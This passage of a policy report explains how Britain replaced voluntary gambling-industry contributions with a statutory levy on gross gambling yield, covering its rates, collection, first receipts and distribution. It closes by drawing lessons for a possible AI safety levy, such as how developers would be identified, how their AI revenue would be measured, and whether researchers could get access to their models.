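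In 2019 five large companies (now four, after mergers) promised to raise their contributions over four years from 0.1 to 1 percent of gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus their winnings. The industry's total contributions rose from about £10 million in 2019 to more than £53 million in 2022–23. Unlike OpenAI's promise of compute, this one was tied to a figure that grew with the business and that the companies already reported to a regulator. The government could also have imposed a levy if they had broken the promise. The weakness was that the four companies supplied the vast majority of the money, while many others, in the government's view, did not pay their fair share.

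More than £46 million of the £53 million went to one charity, GambleAware, which paid for treatment, public campaigns and research. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) cites a perception that the industry had inappropriate influence over where the money went and how recipients used it. This doesn't show that the money distorted any particular study, but a funder can shape a field just by choosing which questions to fund. *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion article in LabourList, argues that companies favored groups that focused on gamblers' behavior rather than on addictive products.

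The suspicion did damage whether or not it was justified. NHS England took £1.2 million a year from GambleAware for its specialist clinics until April 2022, when it stopped because the money came from voluntary industry contributions. Gambling research also remained a small field, with a few people producing most of the British studies, though the government attributes this partly to the subject's low status among academics.

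### How the government set the rates

The industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, offered to extend the voluntary system, with its online members paying 1 percent and its casinos 0.4 percent. The government proposed nearly the same rates in October 2023, so they disagreed less about the rates than about whether payment should be compulsory and who should control the money.

The government first set a target of £90 million to £100 million a year, about twice what the voluntary system raised. It based this on the cost of comparable services in other areas of health, and admitted that it lacked the evidence to calculate how much gambling services needed. It then looked for percentage rates that would raise that amount. When the Commission's data showed that the proposed rates would raise only about £84 million, the government increased most of them.

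| Type of license | Proposed in 2023 | Final rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online casinos, betting and bingo | 1 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Gambling software | 1 percent online, 0.4 percent otherwise | 1.1 percent |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.4 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Bingo halls, adult arcades and racecourse bookmakers | 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Family arcades | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Makers of gambling machines | 1 percent online, 0.4 percent otherwise | 0.1 percent |
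| Pool betting, in which winners share the stakes | 1 percent online, 0.4 percent otherwise | 0.1 percent |
| Lotteries for good causes | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |

Online companies pay more because online gambling is more strongly associated with harm and because casinos and betting shops cost more to run. In a 2018 survey in England, 4.2 percent of people who gambled online had a gambling problem, compared with 1.3 percent of all gamblers. Public health groups replied that plenty of harm occurs in betting shops and that "the polluter pays" should be the rule. The government said it couldn't work out what share of the harm each product causes, partly because people with gambling problems often use several.

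New Zealand ties its levy more closely to harm than Britain does, using a formula that takes into account how much players spend in each gambling sector and how many people seek treatment because of that sector. In Britain, an online bingo site pays the same 1.1 percent as an online slots site, although ministers told Parliament that slots are the riskiest gambling product, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th January 2025* (2025).

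The government changed the levy in response to some of the industry's objections. Companies with several licenses complained of double taxation, since a casino could have paid a higher rate on its license to maintain machines than on the gambling itself, so the government cut the rate for machine licenses to 0.1 percent. It had also planned to charge the four largest companies 1 percent immediately while the others caught up over three years. The four objected that this would punish them for having volunteered. Instead, every company paid the full rate from the first year, which answered the objection and raised more money sooner.

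Lotteries for good causes asked for an exemption from the levy. The 2005 act doesn't let the government exempt a class of license holders, so they pay the lowest rate, 0.1 percent. This restriction protects the levy from the kind of lobbying that produced exemptions elsewhere, though a rate that low is close to an exemption. The National Lottery operates under a separate law and pays nothing. Pubs with gambling machines don't pay either, because the Commission doesn't license them.

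### One company's bill

Suppose customers stake £5 billion at a company's online casino in a year and win back £4.7 billion. The casino's gross gambling yield is £300 million, and the company owes a levy of 1.1 percent of that, or £3.3 million. It also owes £500,000 on its betting shops' yield of £100 million and £40,000 on its bingo halls' yield of £20 million. The total is £3.84 million, or 0.91 percent of the company's whole yield.

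A company owes the levy even if wages, advertising and other taxes leave it with a loss. The government rejected net profit as the basis for the levy because it would have required a new calculation, and rejected total receipts because they ignore differences in costs. Gross gambling yield was a compromise, and the Gambling Commission already collected data on it.

*The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) give no credits for a company's own safety programs or past donations, so a company can't reduce its bill by relabeling ordinary work as safety spending. The levy charges a higher rate on online yield than on yield from shops, so its effective rate tends to rise as gambling moves online. If £50 million of a company's yield shifted from its shops to its website, its bill would rise by £300,000.

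The levy still charges some revenue twice. If an online casino with a yield of £100 million pays another company £15 million for software, the casino owes £1.1 million and the supplier owes £165,000. If the casino wrote its own software, only the £1.1 million would be due. Economists warned of the same repeated taxation with tokens, but at the levy's rates the added cost is small.

The government originally planned to exempt companies with a yield below £500,000. An online business with a yield of £2 million could have avoided £20,000 a year in levy by splitting into five companies, which would have saved it money if the extra licenses cost less than that. The government dropped the threshold after finding that it would exempt about 80 percent of license holders. Thresholds of £250,000 and £100,000 would have exempted about as many. Now a license holder is exempt only if its bill is £10 or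 less, which for an online company means a yield of about £900 or less.

A company must pay the levy by October 1, and the amount is based on its yield in the year that ended in March. If it doesn't pay, the Commission has to revoke its license unless the failure was an administrative error. Losing the right to operate would cost almost any company far more than 1.1 percent of its yield.

### The first receipts

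The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd December 2025* (2025). That was almost £20 million above the top of the government's target range. The Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* puts the industry's yield for 2024–25 at £16.4 billion, so the effective rate was about 0.7 percent. The rate on the companies that pay is probably higher, because industry totals usually include the National Lottery.

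The second payment was due by October 2026. *Britain's gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the yield used to calculate it grew by 4.4 percent. If receipts grew at the same rate, they would reach about £125 million without any change in the law.

About £60 million of the £120 million is additional funding, which is still a large increase. The rest replaces the £53 million that companies gave under the voluntary requirement, which ended when the levy began, and the roughly £7 million a year that the health service spent on specialist clinics, which the levy now covers.

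The gambling industry's main argument against higher taxes is that they push customers toward illegal sites. LBC's *Gambling firms backlash after Chancellor hits them with tax rise* (2026) reports that the Betting and Gaming Council made this argument after the 2026 budget raised the tax on higher-stakes machines from 20 to 25 percent. The tax on online gaming had risen from 21 to 40 percent that April. A levy of 1.1 percent is small compared with these taxes and gives customers little reason to leave licensed companies.

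### Who spends the money

Half of the levy goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. The table compares these shares with what GambleAware spent before the levy. Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* gives the research share for 2025–26 as £22.1 million, which implies about £110 million in total and lets us calculate the other two amounts. Collection costs or later corrections may explain why this total is less than the £120 million announced earlier.

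| Purpose | GambleAware's earlier spending | Levy, 2025–26 | Who distributes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | £25 million | £55 million | NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Prevention | £20 million | £33 million | A public health office in England and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Research | £9 million | £22 million | UK Research and Innovation and the Gambling Commission |

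By May 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, had used levy money to pay for 32 quick reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships and a national center led by four universities. A gambling company that dislikes a finding can't punish the researchers by giving less next year, because the law sets its payment and UKRI awards the grants. It is too early to tell whether the research has improved.

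The money still depends on political decisions, because the regulations set the levy's rates but not how the proceeds are split between research, prevention and treatment. Ministers could move money from research to treatment without changing the regulations. The Gambling Act 2005 limits spending to gambling harm and the aims of gambling regulation, which should stop the Treasury from using the levy for roads or schools. Ministers have promised a formal review by 2030.

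### The change from old funders to new

Replacing GambleAware was harder than collecting the levy. Charities provided about 90 percent of treatment and support in England, mostly through a network GambleAware funded. GambleAware was due to stop providing funding around April 2026, but in December 2025 ministers still had not announced how charities would apply for treatment money. Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026) records that a month later a member of Parliament asked how the government would help providers keep their staff.

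The government also plans to abolish NHS England, which it had just put in charge of treatment money. SBC News (2026) reported that this left treatment charities with unanswered questions. Regional health boards are due to take over. They will get £15.9 million of the levy in 2026–27 for NHS gambling services, according to Parallel Parliament.

The first prevention grants in England gave £25.4 million to charities and community groups. The Stratford Observer's *UK to allocate £25.4m to tackle gambling-related harm* notes that local councils get another £12 million. Together these sums exceed the £33 million prevention share for the whole of Britain, so they probably draw on more than one year of the levy.

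LabourList's article complains that officials rejected some independent charities over unspecified problems with eligibility or background checks, while approving older charities with healthy reserves from years of industry funding. The article was written by a supporter of stricter gambling rules, and charities with long records may have found the checks easier to pass. But the complaint identifies a real difficulty, because the most experienced groups had gained their experience with the industry's money. *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that officials added seven groups in November, bringing the total to 40.

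A House of Commons committee raised a broader objection after health officials told it that their approach to prevention was "through the levy and not through regulation" and that advertising was largely outside the levy's scope. Education campaigns may achieve little if companies can advertise almost everywhere. Still, the levy didn't replace regulation altogether, because ministers took it to Parliament together with limits on stakes in online slots.

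### Licenses, returns and a separate collector

Britain could collect the levy quickly because every company that serves British gamblers, including foreign ones, already needs a license. The Gambling Commission knew which companies owed money and could close down any that refused to pay. American AI developers don't need a license to train or sell a model, so a government would first have to identify which developers owed the levy, then rely on fines or court orders to collect it.

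The Commission also had the figures it needed, because it calculates each bill from the quarterly returns companies already file, as the law firm Harris Hagan explains. AI developers file no equivalent return. A listed company publishes its total revenue, but if it sells AI bundled with other products, it can be hard to tell how much of that revenue comes from AI. The quarterly compute reports in Governor Newsom's plan could eventually fill this gap, once regulators and developers agree on what to count.

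Varying the rates by risk would also be harder for an AI safety levy. Britain could charge online casinos more than bingo halls because they already held different licenses. Lawmakers could charge developers more for the most capable models, but they would have to define that category themselves and keep revising it as training methods improved.

A separate collector is the easiest part to copy, since tax agencies and public research funders already exist. But independent researchers also need access to what they study. UKRI plans to explore how gambling companies could share data, and AI safety researchers would need access to developers' models. A levy can fund their work, but a developer could still refuse access unless the law required it.
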